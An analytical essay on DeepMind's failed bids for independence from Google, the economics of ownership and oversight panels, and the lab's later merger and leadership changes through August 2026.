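Even during these talks, Google was finding new uses for the lab. Its executives wanted to return to the Chinese market, and they hoped that a match between AlphaGo and Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player, would help. Former employees told Olson that Hassabis was uneasy, because a win would look like a machine crushing another human and a loss would spoil the triumph over Lee Sedol. He apparently could not prevent the match, but he persuaded Pichai to present it as a trial of a newer version that ran on a single machine with a Google chip. AlphaGo won all three games in Wuzhen in May 2017, though the Chinese authorities blocked the broadcast for almost everyone in the country.

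Soon afterwards, Hassabis and Suleyman took the staff to Scotland and told them about the separation. Mallaby says this happened in June 2017 at Aviemore, a resort in the Highlands. Olson dates it to May, a few weeks after the match with Ke Jie, but that match ended on 27 May, so June must be right.

The founders told the more than 300 people there that DeepMind would become a nonprofit organisation, like the United Nations or the Gates Foundation, and that Google would hold some of the shares. It is unclear what this meant, since a company limited by guarantee has no shares. Google might have become a member or owned part of a subsidiary, or the founders may have simplified the plan for a large audience. The founders expected to complete the change by September. People who attended told Olson that the staff were delighted because they could keep their tech company salaries while working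 for the public good.

The founders asked everyone to keep the plan secret, even from colleagues. Staff sometimes had to call it "watermelon" or discuss it only on encrypted apps such as Signal. Some managers advised them not to mention it in Gmail, which belonged to Google, the other side in the negotiation.

Days later, according to Mallaby, Google sent back the draft agreement with its changes marked, and the deal collapsed. Hassabis and Suleyman had announced the separation before Google signed the agreement. Google knew that several hundred employees were now waiting for a separation that the two men could not deliver.

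For a long time afterwards, managers kept telling staff the separation was six months away. Engineers began to doubt it would ever happen, partly because nobody could explain how parts of it would work. Suleyman wanted legally binding rules on what Google could do with DeepMind's technology. When employees asked whether DeepMind could sue Google for using the technology for military purposes, they got no clear answer. Managers also asked staff to draft guidelines against using AI to abuse human rights or for "bad purposes", but no one could define "bad purposes".

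This vagueness is somewhat understandable, because any list of forbidden uses for a technology that does not yet exist will be too narrow or too loose. A separate DeepMind would at least have had directors whom Google could not dismiss, so it could have sued or, better, withdrawn the licence. But a lab that depends on a single company for its money would hesitate to do either. The long wait also hurt DeepMind's existing ethics work. DeepMind had said in 2017 that its small ethics team would grow to 25 people within a year. The team reached only 15, and a former manager told Olson that the leadership was too absorbed in leaving Google.

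### Fifteen billion dollars

Mallaby dates Google's best offer to 2018, when a term sheet proposed that Google give DeepMind $15 billion over ten years. Olson reports the same sum, citing a person familiar with the document, but gives $16 billion in a later chapter. By her account, DeepMind would have partially separated, with its own trustees overseeing the most powerful AI, and Alphabet would have kept a stake.

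Olson places this document before the meeting in Scotland. Mallaby describes two term sheets, one from 2016 for the Alphabet company and one from 2018 that included the money, and the simplest explanation is that Olson's sources treated them as one. The timing affects how one judges Google. If the $15 billion was already on offer in early 2017, the founders had good reason to make their announcement. If it came only in 2018, Google made a more generous offer after the collapse than before it.

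The funding would have changed more than any of the board designs. At $1.5 billion a year, more than twice what DeepMind lost in 2019, it would have let the lab plan for a decade without asking Pichai for each year's budget. Directors are in a much stronger position to vote against their owner's wishes when the funding is already settled. But if the terms had let Google pay yearly and withhold a payment over a disagreement, it would have kept most of its control over the lab.

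A fixed sum also carried a risk that few people saw in 2018. Building the strongest models became far more expensive in the following years, and by 2025 Alphabet was spending about $15 billion on capital projects every two months. If DeepMind had relied on its grant, it would have had to ask Google or another funder for more money well before the ten years were up.

Hassabis took comfort from Pichai having personally signed the term sheet, and often mentioned it to colleagues. The signature suggested that Google was serious this time. But a term sheet is normally only a basis for further negotiation, and Olson is clear that this one did not bind Google.

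The deal fell through after John Giannandrea, Google's head of search and AI, left for Apple in April 2018. Because the document was not binding, the deal depended on people at Google who still wanted it, and Giannandrea had been one of them. Legally, his departure should have made no difference, because if Pichai had signed, the offer was the company's and Google could have appointed someone else to finish the contract.

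### The last two years

Much less is known about the talks after 2018, and most of the evidence comes from Olson. The founders returned to the idea of making DeepMind a company limited by guarantee, which they hoped would let them combine business, science and altruism. They had fewer allies than before, and soon fewer founders were involved.

DeepMind removed Suleyman from his management role in late 2019 after an independent legal investigation. Former employees told Olson of complaints that he had bullied staff. After his removal, Google made him a vice-president for AI at its headquarters in California.

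At Google he became less worried about corporate control. Someone who knew his thinking told Olson that he had grown more comfortable with Google controlling AGI than with leaving it to himself, Hassabis and a few trusted colleagues. Six trustees were a small group to hold that much power, whereas a public company had thousands of shareholders and employees who could influence its decisions. Employee protests had already made Google give up a Pentagon contract.

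This is a fair criticism of the trustee plan from one of its designers. But the comparison makes Google look better than it should, because Page and Brin could outvote all the other shareholders, and employees could only protest. Suleyman also had a new job at Google when he made the comparison.

In the same year, Google closed two groups of outside advisers. It disbanded an AI advisory council about a week after announcing it, following protests over one member's views on gay and transgender people. It also ended the outside panel on DeepMind's health work. Olson writes that Google did not want outsiders constantly looking for faults in its work. By then, DeepMind's founders were asking Google to accept trustees with far more authority than either group had held.

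Hassabis lost his main ally when Page left that December. Former employees recalled that Hassabis had until then been able to go over Pichai's head to Page when Google asked too much of the lab. Once Pichai had Page's job, only the board and the shareholders were above him.

The talks ended in late April 2021. Hassabis told the whole staff on a video call that Google had ended any plan for DeepMind to become a separate legal entity. During the call, one engineer messaged a colleague that they had got nothing. Olson adds that the eminent people who had agreed to serve as independent directors also had to be told that the project was off, which caused some embarrassment.

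The Wall Street Journal published the story the following month. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021) relays the newspaper's report that the lab's leaders had proposed several options, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. According to TechYes, people familiar with the plans told the Journal that the founders believed such powerful AI "shouldn’t be controlled by a single corporate entity". Google had replied that a nonprofit structure made no sense given how much money it had put into the lab.

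DeepMind did get an ethics board, but it was very different from any the founders had proposed. The newspaper described it as "staffed mostly by senior Google executives", and Olson identified it as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review body. In her later book, Olson writes that it consisted only of Google executives, with nobody from DeepMind. She may have learned more by then, or the membership may have changed. If the book is right, DeepMind had no seats and the board had no outside members, whereas the proposed 3-3-3 board would have given DeepMind three seats and let it win a vote with the support of two outsiders. According to TechYes, the newspaper's report did not mention what had become of the ethics board promised in 2014.

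A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" over the years, and that it kept "operational autonomy". This was probably true of the lab's daily work, since Hassabis still chose most of the research. But Google had granted that autonomy, and no agreement with an outside body prevented Google from withdrawing it.

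On the call, Hassabis presented the outcome as good news. He told the staff that staying with Google would bring the money needed to reach AGI, and that DeepMind would go on working independently. Everyone would also get a new email address ending in DeepMind.com instead of Google.com.

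## Why did the bids for independence fail?

When the talks ended in 2021, Google said it had put too much money into the lab for a nonprofit to make sense. Money was only part of the reason. Pichai thought AI was too central to Google's business to sit in a separate company, Google owned nearly everything an independent DeepMind would have needed, and its leaders distrusted outside overseers. The evidence for these explanations is uneven, and some of them apply to only some of the plans.

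### AI as Google's core business

Alphabet's Other Bets, such as the driverless taxi company Waymo, were businesses that Google could operate without. According to Mallaby, Pichai objected in November 2016 that AI did not belong in this group, because Google needed it for search and for its cloud business, which rents computing power and software to other companies.

Pichai had also made this argument outside the negotiation. In a letter to Alphabet's shareholders that April, he had predicted a move from a "mobile first" world to an "AI first" one. Google Translate began switching to neural networks that autumn, and DeepMind's software had cut the energy Google used to cool its data centres by up to 40%. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) mentions that Pichai had called AI the key to Google's future.

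In November 2021, about six months after the talks ended, Alphabet announced Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company, as a separate business in Other Bets with Hassabis as its chief executive. So Alphabet's leaders had no general objection to Hassabis running a company outside Google, and the one they let him run was in a field that search did not depend on.

Still, Pichai's strategy doesn't fully explain why the bids failed. Google had its own AI researchers at Google Brain, who had done the work on Translate, so losing DeepMind would not have left it without expertise. The 2017 plan also offered Google an exclusive licence to use DeepMind's inventions in search. And Pichai reportedly signed a term sheet in 2018 for a partial separation, which is odd if AI was too important to let go. He may have been willing to consider a separation on the right terms, or he may have been delaying while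 the researchers kept working.

A licence would have covered the uses both sides could name in 2017, but Google had more reason to worry about uses nobody had thought of yet.

### The owner decides what the contract leaves out

The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart studied this problem in a 1986 paper, *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*. They started from the fact that two companies that depend on each other cannot write a contract covering every situation. The companies can agree on specific terms, such as a price or a delivery date, but somebody must decide everything else. Grossman and Hart called the power to make those decisions the residual right of control. In their theory, owning an asset means holding that right.

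One of their examples is the insurance business, where either the insurer or the agent can own the client list. The contract may specify the agent's commission exactly in both cases. But if the insurer owns the list, an agent who leaves has to find new customers, and if the agent owns it, the insurer needs the agent's permission to approach them. Ownership decides who has the weaker position if the two fall out, and both know this while they are still on good terms.

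A little algebra shows how this affects a negotiation. Suppose that working together is worth V, that Google would get g if the talks failed, and that the founders would get d. If the two sides split the gain from an agreement equally, the founders end up with:

d + (V − g − d) / 2

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Google and DeepMind's founders can create 100 in value by working together. If Google owns the technology, it would get 60 without the founders, and they would get 10 by starting again. Working together therefore adds 30, and if the two sides split that equally, the founders get 10 + 15 = 25. If DeepMind owns the technology instead, the founders would get 50 on their own and Google would get 20. Working together still adds 30, so the founders' share rises to 50 + 15 = 65, although the technology and the people are the same. The founders mostly wanted control, not money, but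 similarly, the side that can manage better without a deal gets more of its terms.

Google did not need a deal, because it employed the researchers, directly or through companies it owned, and held the intellectual property. Non-compete terms restricted the founders from working for or starting a rival, and non-solicit terms restricted them from recruiting their colleagues. English courts enforce such terms only as far as they consider reasonable, so these would not have bound the founders indefinitely, but a founder who waited for them to expire would still have had to leave the code with Google.

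The lab's more recent documents show that it would have little to take with it if it left Alphabet. DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, a statement on Alphabet's website, confirms that other Alphabet companies employ the entire workforce. At the end of 2024, the British company's tangible assets, which would include computers and furniture, had a book value of £176,000. Its board that year consisted of Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, and did not include Hassabis. Companies House, the British company register, lists DeepMind Holdings as having at least 75% of the votes and the right to appoint or remove directors. That entry dates from November 2019, late in the talks, but Alphabet itself had been on the register before then.

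The 2014 agreement complicates this, since it reportedly stopped Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, published in the magazine *1843*, brought the agreement to light. If the agreement was as strong as the article's source believed, the founders held a right that Google could not simply ignore. They don't seem to have got much use out of it, and a right to stop Google from taking the technology would not by itself have let them leave with it.

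### Promises about a technology nobody could specify

Safety promises are especially hard to write into this kind of contract. Suppose that in 2017 the founders had got Google to sign a contract that banned weapons, mass surveillance, and the release of AGI without the trustees' consent. A few years later the lab builds a language model that can help a beginner make a dangerous virus. The model isn't AGI or a weapon in the ordinary sense, so the contract doesn't cover it and the owner decides whether to release it.

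The founders could have added a general clause against harmful uses, but someone would have had to judge what was harmful. Unless the contract named somebody else, the company running the model would have made that judgement every day. DeepMind's staff had the same trouble with "bad purposes". In 2017, when the lab was famous for playing Go, nobody could have written down what a chatbot with a billion users should refuse to do.

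The founders proposed giving the open questions to trustees or to a board with independent members. This was the right answer to the drafting problem, but Google was unlikely to accept it because the power to decide open questions about a technology is most of what an owner has. Whatever the lawyers called the new body, if it worked, Google would give up part of what it had bought.

Grossman and Hart's theory also provides a reasonable argument for Google's side. Google would have spent less on chips for a lab whose trustees could later refuse to let it use the results. Under the theory, when no contract can protect the investments, ownership should go to the side whose investment matters more. In 2014 that side was arguably DeepMind, whose researchers had ideas that few others had. The case for Google grew stronger as models came to need far more computing power.

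However, the theory counts only the gains of the two parties to the contract. If a model harms millions of people outside the contract, the theory doesn't count their losses. The founders' case for independence was about those people, so an arrangement could be efficient in Grossman and Hart's sense and still be wrong for AGI.

### A lab with one customer

DeepMind files annual accounts in Britain, so its finances are the best-documented part of the story. It made heavy losses during the talks and first reported a profit for 2020. The table covers three of the loss-making years and 2022 to 2024.

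| Year | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54.4 million | Loss of £302.2 million |
| 2018 | £102.8 million | Loss of £470.2 million |
| 2019 | £265.5 million | Loss of £476.6 million |
| 2022 | £1,081 million | Profit of £61 million |
| 2023 | £1,527 million | Profit of £113 million |
| 2024 | £1,325 million | Profit of £174 million |

DeepMind's finances in 2018, when Google was reportedly offering it $15 billion, look dire for a company hoping to leave. Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* puts that year's staff costs at £398 million, and the year's revenue would have covered about three months of them. DeepMind also had £1.04 billion of debt due within a year. It owed £883 million of this to Alphabet, according to City AM's *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*.

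Google then waived a £1.1 billion loan to DeepMind in 2019, according to *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (Thomson, 2020). The waiver covered most of DeepMind's losses from 2017 to 2019, which totalled £1.25 billion. The 2024 balance sheet still includes a "capital contribution" of £1,115 million, which is almost certainly the same money. Because DeepMind was a subsidiary, cancelling its debt only moved money within the group. An independent DeepMind would have had to repay a loan like this or persuade Google to write it off as part of the separation.

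Even DeepMind's revenue came from its owner, Alphabet. Bloomberg's *Google's DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020) attributes the jump in revenue in 2019 largely to research that DeepMind did for Alphabet. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) lists payments from other Alphabet companies as its only source of revenue in 2022 and 2023. The same was true in 2024.

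The later profits therefore don't show that the lab could now support itself. According to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, DeepMind charges its sister companies for research and adds a margin. A company paid in this way makes a profit as long as its owner keeps ordering research. Tax rules limit how far Alphabet can choose the price, since companies in the same group are supposed to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would pay. Even so, the margin can vary a good deal. Operating profit rose from about 10% of administrative costs in 2023 to 19% in 2024. Revenue fell by 13% in 2024, during an AI boom, which also suggests that these figures are a poor measure of what the lab is worth.

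DeepMind also could not save its profits to pay for a later exit. In 2023 it paid its parent a dividend of £175 million, more than it earned that year. Its directors rely on a written assurance that Google will support the company for at least twelve months. Such assurances are routine for subsidiaries, but the founders had hoped for ten years of guaranteed funding.

All this weakened the founders' threat to leave, but it does not explain why Google wanted to keep them. DeepMind was losing £470 million a year, and an owner interested only in the accounts would have been happy to let it go, particularly if Hoffman and other investors were willing to fund it. Google kept it and offered billions more because it valued something other than DeepMind's financial results, which points back to Pichai's strategy.

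### The health panel and its questions

Google's leaders also had doubts about the people who would sit on an independent board. DeepMind had already tried outside oversight on a smaller scale, in its work with British hospitals.

DeepMind's health division made Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors and nurses to signs of acute kidney injury, a sudden failure with few early symptoms. Streams used a standard National Health Service formula and no AI. An unpaid panel of nine outsiders, the Independent Review Panel, reviewed the division's work. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired it, and its members included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal The Lancet.

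The panel had unusual freedom. Its members signed no non-disclosure agreements, chose their own subjects, and could hire lawyers and other experts at DeepMind's expense. The only condition was that they publish a report every year. Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, praised the arrangement in comments collected by the Science Media Centre and said that other companies handling sensitive data should copy it. But the panel could only inspect and publish, and had no vote on anything.

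In his foreword to the reviewers' report, Suleyman explained that DeepMind had picked reviewers "who could be angry and critical" (quoted in Suleyman and King, 2017, *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*). He added that he had written this before reading what they had to say.

The panel's first report was fairly gentle, although the British data regulator had just found the original deal with the Royal Free Hospital illegal. The panel agreed that the deal had lacked clarity but found no evidence that DeepMind had breached its agreements, according to ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"*. It also found no sign that DeepMind was sharing patient data with Google, though Digital Health News' *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* (2017) quotes the panel's warning that the public would be hard to convince of this.

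In the second report, published in June 2018, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked how far the division could "insulate itself against Alphabet instructing them" to break a promise, and whether a new chief executive could undo what the current one had agreed. It recommended that DeepMind Health find ways for its public commitments, even those without legal force, to survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners. It also urged the division to entrench its separation from Alphabet.

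Outsiders raised these worries about a hospital app, and the founders had the same worries about AGI. The timing was bad for Google, which was discussing the separation of the whole lab that year.

The panel also examined a promise on DeepMind's website that patient data "will never be connected to Google accounts or services". It pointed out that a breast cancer project was using Google's cloud storage, and that some people might think DeepMind had already broken this promise. The panel did not think so, and noted that many companies use Google's cloud because it is secure, but it asked DeepMind to explain in simple language what "connected" meant. It also wrote that it did not believe the company had a hidden agenda.

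In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) thanked the panel of independent reviewers for "robust challenges" that "make us better". Five months later, in November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join a new health division at Google. It said the panel had suited a British unit but was unlikely to be the right structure for a global one. The handover was complete by September 2019, and the panel did not continue after it.

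Critics accused DeepMind of breaking its promise about patient data. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data and that it would stay separate from Google's other services. On a narrow reading, that kept the promise. But many patients would have understood the promise to mean that Google would not have their records, and now a part of Google was running the app. DeepMind's owner was entitled to reorganise the business, and no contract with the panel prevented it. By November, the reorganisation had settled the question the panel had asked in June.

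### Did the outsiders serve themselves?

According to Mallaby, Brin was suspicious of outside overseers because he expected them to protect their own reputations. Mallaby takes a similar view of the health panel. Outsiders get more attention for attacking Google than for reporting that everything is fine. A trustee with this incentive and the power to block a product might cost the company billions in order to look principled.

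The incentive is real, and would have been stronger for the celebrities the founders wanted as trustees. A former president who approved a model that later caused a disaster would be in the headlines for months, but if the same person blocked a useful model, the public might never know what it had missed. That difference would make a careful trustee too cautious, even one who wasn't vain.

The panel's record is weak evidence that its members were seeking attention. They were kinder to DeepMind than the regulator was, and they defended its use of Google's cloud. Their hardest questions were about governance, and DeepMind had asked for critics. If a company invites criticism and then treats it as evidence of bad faith, no honest overseer can satisfy it. Concern for reputation also helps make an outsider useful. Patients had reason to value Huppert's opinion because covering up a problem could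 have damaged his reputation.

Google's own experiment, an AI council set up in 2019 and called the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, went worse. Its eight members were to meet four times that year. The appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, drew protests, and more than 2,000 employees signed a petition against it. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

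Acquisti's withdrawal partly fits Brin's theory, since he might have lost colleagues' respect by staying on. But the revolt came from Google's employees, who objected to the company's choice of members. The council never had the chance to misuse its position. Google's leaders could fairly have concluded that the company was bad at choosing overseers, but they could easily have concluded instead that any outside body would bring public trouble and few benefits.

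Distrust from these bad experiences probably made the later plans harder to sell, but it can't have been the original reason for refusing. Pichai objected to the first plan in November 2016, eight months before the health panel published anything and more than two years before the council. Only Musk's role in founding OpenAI, after he sat on DeepMind's ethics board, came early enough to have influenced that objection.

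### What a different design could have fixed

Distrust of outsiders mainly hindered plans that relied on famous people. The founders could have proposed overseers more like auditors, with fixed terms, a duty of confidentiality and a short list of questions to answer. Google's leaders might have disliked these overseers too, but could not have accused them so easily of seeking public approval.

Funding was an obstacle to full separation under any legal form, because an independent lab would have needed someone to pay for its staff and computers. It was not an obstacle to creating a board inside Alphabet with a veto, which would have cost a few salaries plus whatever Google lost when the board used its veto.

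Pichai's strategy made him unlikely to accept any plan that took the most advanced research out of Google's control, and his case for keeping control became stronger as AI moved into more of Google's products. A narrow veto, such as one over military sales, would have threatened the search and cloud businesses much less, and Google had accepted a restriction of that kind in 2014.

Google's ownership of DeepMind was the one obstacle that no charter, however well designed, could overcome. After January 2014, every plan needed Google's consent, and the more effectively a plan bound Google, the less reason Google had to agree. Outside pressure might have changed this, such as a new law or a credible threat by most of the senior researchers to resign together.

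## What did the merger with Google Brain change about who is in charge?

For two years after the talks on independence ended, Google kept running two large AI labs. Hassabis led DeepMind in London. Jeff Dean, an engineer who had co-founded Google Brain in the United States in 2011, led Google Research, the division that Brain belonged to. Both men answered to Pichai, the chief executive, so only he could settle a dispute between the labs.

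In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was built on the transformer, a type of neural network that Google's own researchers had developed. Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business. It rushed out a chatbot called Bard, and on 20 April 2023 Pichai announced that DeepMind and Brain would become one unit, Google DeepMind.

Hassabis later gave a practical reason for the merger: "Even someone like Google didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A frontier project is an attempt to build a model as strong as any in the world, and each one would have needed its own supply of scarce chips. Pichai could have given the chips to one lab and left the other to do smaller-scale research, but he put both labs under one leader.

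### What the announcements said

In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis listed the two labs' past successes together, without saying which lab had produced what. DeepMind's successes included AlphaGo, AlphaFold and much of deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Brain's included the transformer and TensorFlow, a widely used software framework for building neural networks. Broadly, DeepMind was known for scientific projects with a clear goal, and Brain for methods and tools that others built on.

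Hassabis became chief executive of the new unit. Dean became Google's chief scientist, which Pichai called an "elevated role", and continued to report to Pichai. But *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) cites two people familiar with the change who said Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams. James Manyika, another executive, took over the rest of Google Research.

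In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, a note to staff, Hassabis (2023) wrote that the unit needed to work faster and "simplify the way we make decisions". He promised to build general AI safely and responsibly but did not mention outside oversight.

Hassabis announced a Scientific Board to oversee the unit's research and direction. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind researcher since its early days, would lead it, and its members would come from across the merged organisations. Hassabis, Legg, Dean, Kavukcuoglu and Zoubin Ghahramani, who joined the research leadership in the merger, would choose them. All five worked for Google. Six years earlier, DeepMind's founders had approached former heads of state to serve as trustees.

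### Did DeepMind lose its separateness, or did Hassabis take over Google's AI?

Before the merger, colleagues at Google had typically seen DeepMind as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in products, according to Alba and Love. After the merger, its main job was to build the models that Google's products ran on. Eli Collins, a vice-president for product, joined Hassabis's leadership team, and Hassabis came to describe the lab as the company's "engine room".

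In February 2023, before the merger, Alphabet told investors that it would start counting DeepMind among its corporate costs instead of under Other Bets, because other parts of the company were using the lab's technology. DeepMind had until then shared an accounting category with Alphabet's separate companies, but it never got the separate status its founders wanted.

DeepMind's leaders gained authority from the merger, even if it was a takeover. The new unit kept DeepMind's name and its chief executive, Hassabis, who now led nearly all of Google's work on its strongest models. Dean, the only scientist at Google with comparable standing, no longer ran a division, and Brain's Ghahramani would report to DeepMind's Kavukcuoglu. The earlier plans for a DeepMind board would not have given DeepMind control of Brain.

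The merger gave Hassabis influence over safety decisions for every frontier model at Google, but it weakened the threat to leave, which had been the founders' main source of bargaining power. Brain's researchers had never been part of DeepMind's push for independence and had no particular reason to follow its founders out of Google. Their work also now went into the same models as DeepMind's, so a departing group could hardly have claimed the technology as its own.

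Hassabis also seems to have made fairly limited use of his new authority over Gemini. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) cites two people who said he handed much of its management to deputies soon after starting the project in 2023.

### More teams for the lab, and a second boss for Kavukcuoglu

In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that the remaining model-building teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind. He wanted "compute-intensive model building in one place", with a single point of access for each product division that needed a model. A team working on Gmail or Android now had to get its frontier model from Hassabis's organisation, because no other group inside Google supplied one.

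Under the same memo, Google Research's responsible AI teams moved to Google DeepMind to be nearer to the teams building the models. Responsible AI is Google's name for work on problems such as bias, misuse and unreliable answers. Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety organisation, which was getting more money for testing AI.

Pichai argued that this made accountability clearer. Staff who sit next to the developers can find a problem months before launch, when it is easier to fix. But they and the developers report to the same boss, who has a deadline to meet. The Trust and Safety teams had more distance from the lab but were still inside Google, and the memo did not explain what would happen if the two groups disagreed.

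In October 2024 Pichai put Hassabis in charge of the Gemini app, the chatbot originally called Bard. Pichai wrote in a memo, quoted in TipRanks' *Google moves Gemini app team to DeepMind unit in reorganization*, that the move would "improve feedback loops" and help Google get new models into the app quickly. Hassabis, who had once hoped to run a research organisation that licensed its inventions to Google, was now responsible for one of Google's main consumer products.

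In 2025 Pichai named Kavukcuoglu, one of Hassabis's deputies, Google's chief AI architect, with the rank of senior vice-president and the task of getting Gemini into more products. Reuters, which saw the memo to company leaders, reported that Kavukcuoglu would answer to Pichai in this job while remaining the lab's chief technology officer under Hassabis, and that he would move from London to California. Google's website also lists him as chief AI architect in its *Featured authors*.

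Kavukcuoglu, who was in charge of the models, reported to both Hassabis and Pichai, so Pichai no longer needed to go through Hassabis to reach him. If Pichai had wanted Gemini in a product sooner than Hassabis did, Kavukcuoglu would have had conflicting instructions, and Pichai outranked Hassabis. Four people told Cai that some of the lab's leaders lost influence in the months that followed, while Kavukcuoglu became the central figure in Gemini's development. One of them said that Kavukcuoglu had Sergey Brin's backing.

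### August 2026

By the summer of 2026, Google was under pressure again. Gemini 3 had briefly led the field in November 2025, but its successor, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed three release dates. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI in June. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic the same week.

On 5 August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, a newly created position. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and kept his job as chief AI architect, but Pichai did not make him chief executive of the lab. He remains a senior vice-president, the rank Pichai had already given him, and reports to Pichai.

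Dean left Google on the same day, along with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, three of its best-known engineers and researchers. A Google spokesperson said the timing was a coincidence, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Alphabet's shares fell about 4%.

The four are starting a company called Discovery Loop to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. It is a public benefit corporation, an American type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. Dean told the New York Times that being outside a public company allowed for decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

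DeepMind's founders had spent years asking Google for much the same freedom. Google agreed to invest in Dean's company and supply it with computing power, but Dean was asking for far less than they had. He took three colleagues and left Gemini behind, whereas the founders had wanted to take a whole lab.

Accounts of Hassabis's move differ mainly over how much it changed. Two people familiar with his thinking told Albergotti (*Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, 2026) that nobody had forced him out. They said he had found little satisfaction in being a technology executive and had been passing his Gemini duties to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year. Peers took much the same view in The Information. This is plausible and fits what Cai's sources said about 2025, but people close to Hassabis had an obvious reason to describe his departure as voluntary.

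Cai reports in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* that senior leaders in Google's cloud business cheered the leadership change because they thought Kavukcuoglu would make Gemini more product-oriented. Insiders had earlier told Reuters that Hassabis worked against some projects that could have brought Alphabet revenue or helped it in the AI race. His allies at Google denied that he had neglected the business.

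If those insiders were right, Hassabis had been able to slow down commercial projects without any formal right to stop them. That would be evidence of how much influence a respected chief executive could have inside Google. The lab may have lost that influence in August, although no source says that he opposed those projects on safety grounds.

### The firewall

*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that engineers at the lab feared for the "firewall" between the lab and its parent. Google had refused to create a legal barrier, so the separation they valued consisted of the lab's own chief executive, its headquarters in another country, and the habit of letting it choose its research.

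*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes one engineer who called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Another said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting to California, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

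Kavukcuoglu was a DeepMind researcher, not an executive whom Pichai sent in from the advertising business to run the lab. He had been at DeepMind for 13 years, started its deep learning team, and worked on DQN, the program that learned to play Atari games.

The day after the announcement, though, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several nontechnical teams would leave the lab and join Google's corporate structure, according to two people who knew about the meeting and spoke to Cai. Cai does not name the teams, which matters because moving the recruiters would change much less than moving the people who work on policy. There was no immediate word on what would happen to the groups under Dean and the other departing leaders, some of whom had been unusually free to do research unrelated to Gemini.

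"Research autonomy" also sounds narrower than the "operational autonomy" DeepMind's spokesperson had claimed in 2021. A lab could be completely free to choose its experiments while its parent decided which models to sell, to whom and how soon.

### What the chair can decide

In most companies, the chair leads the board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive. Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, and none of the reporting on the August change mentions a board for Hassabis to lead. The lab's British company has directors, but Hassabis was not one of them in 2024.

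Available descriptions of Hassabis's job present it as advisory. According to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026), he will work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters" and advise Kavukcuoglu and Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app. An Alphabet spokesperson told Reuters that Hassabis would have few direct reports and would study the effects of AGI on society. Google also told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu has the final say on the lab's major decisions.

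So if Hassabis thought a planned model was too dangerous to train and Kavukcuoglu disagreed, Kavukcuoglu's view would prevail. Hassabis could then go to Pichai, who might well listen, since Hassabis is a Nobel laureate and Pichai had just put him in charge of thinking about AGI. He could also resign publicly, which would greatly embarrass Google. Both are real forms of pressure, but he could have used either without the title.

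Hassabis may have gained some influence by giving up management. He has more time to think about safety, and he no longer has to defend a late product to investors. But executives tend to lose influence once they stop controlling budgets and staff. Dean, for example, took a chief scientist's title in 2023 and gave up his large teams, and by August 2026, Peers reports, colleagues were saying that he had become less central to Gemini. Some of the lab's engineers wondered whether the chair's role would end with Hassabis leaving altogether.

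He does still have executive power at Isomorphic Labs, where he remains chief executive.

### Who gets the chips

Control over computing power is the most practical form of control at an AI lab, because researchers need chips to run experiments. Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and has greatly changed how it allocates them since DeepMind and Google Brain were separate labs.

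Google Brain gave each researcher credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where prices rose and fell with demand. According to *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, some researchers pooled their credits or used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. DeepMind was more hierarchical. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo there, recalled having plenty of computing power for it. Models were then small enough that most researchers could do useful work with a modest share.

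Large language models ended that. Google still has a pool of chips for individual researchers, but the pool shrinks when the company trains a big model. Andrew Dai, a former researcher at the lab, said that one large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people never went back to theirs. Researchers learned to propose short projects that might improve the next Gemini, because managers were more likely to approve them.

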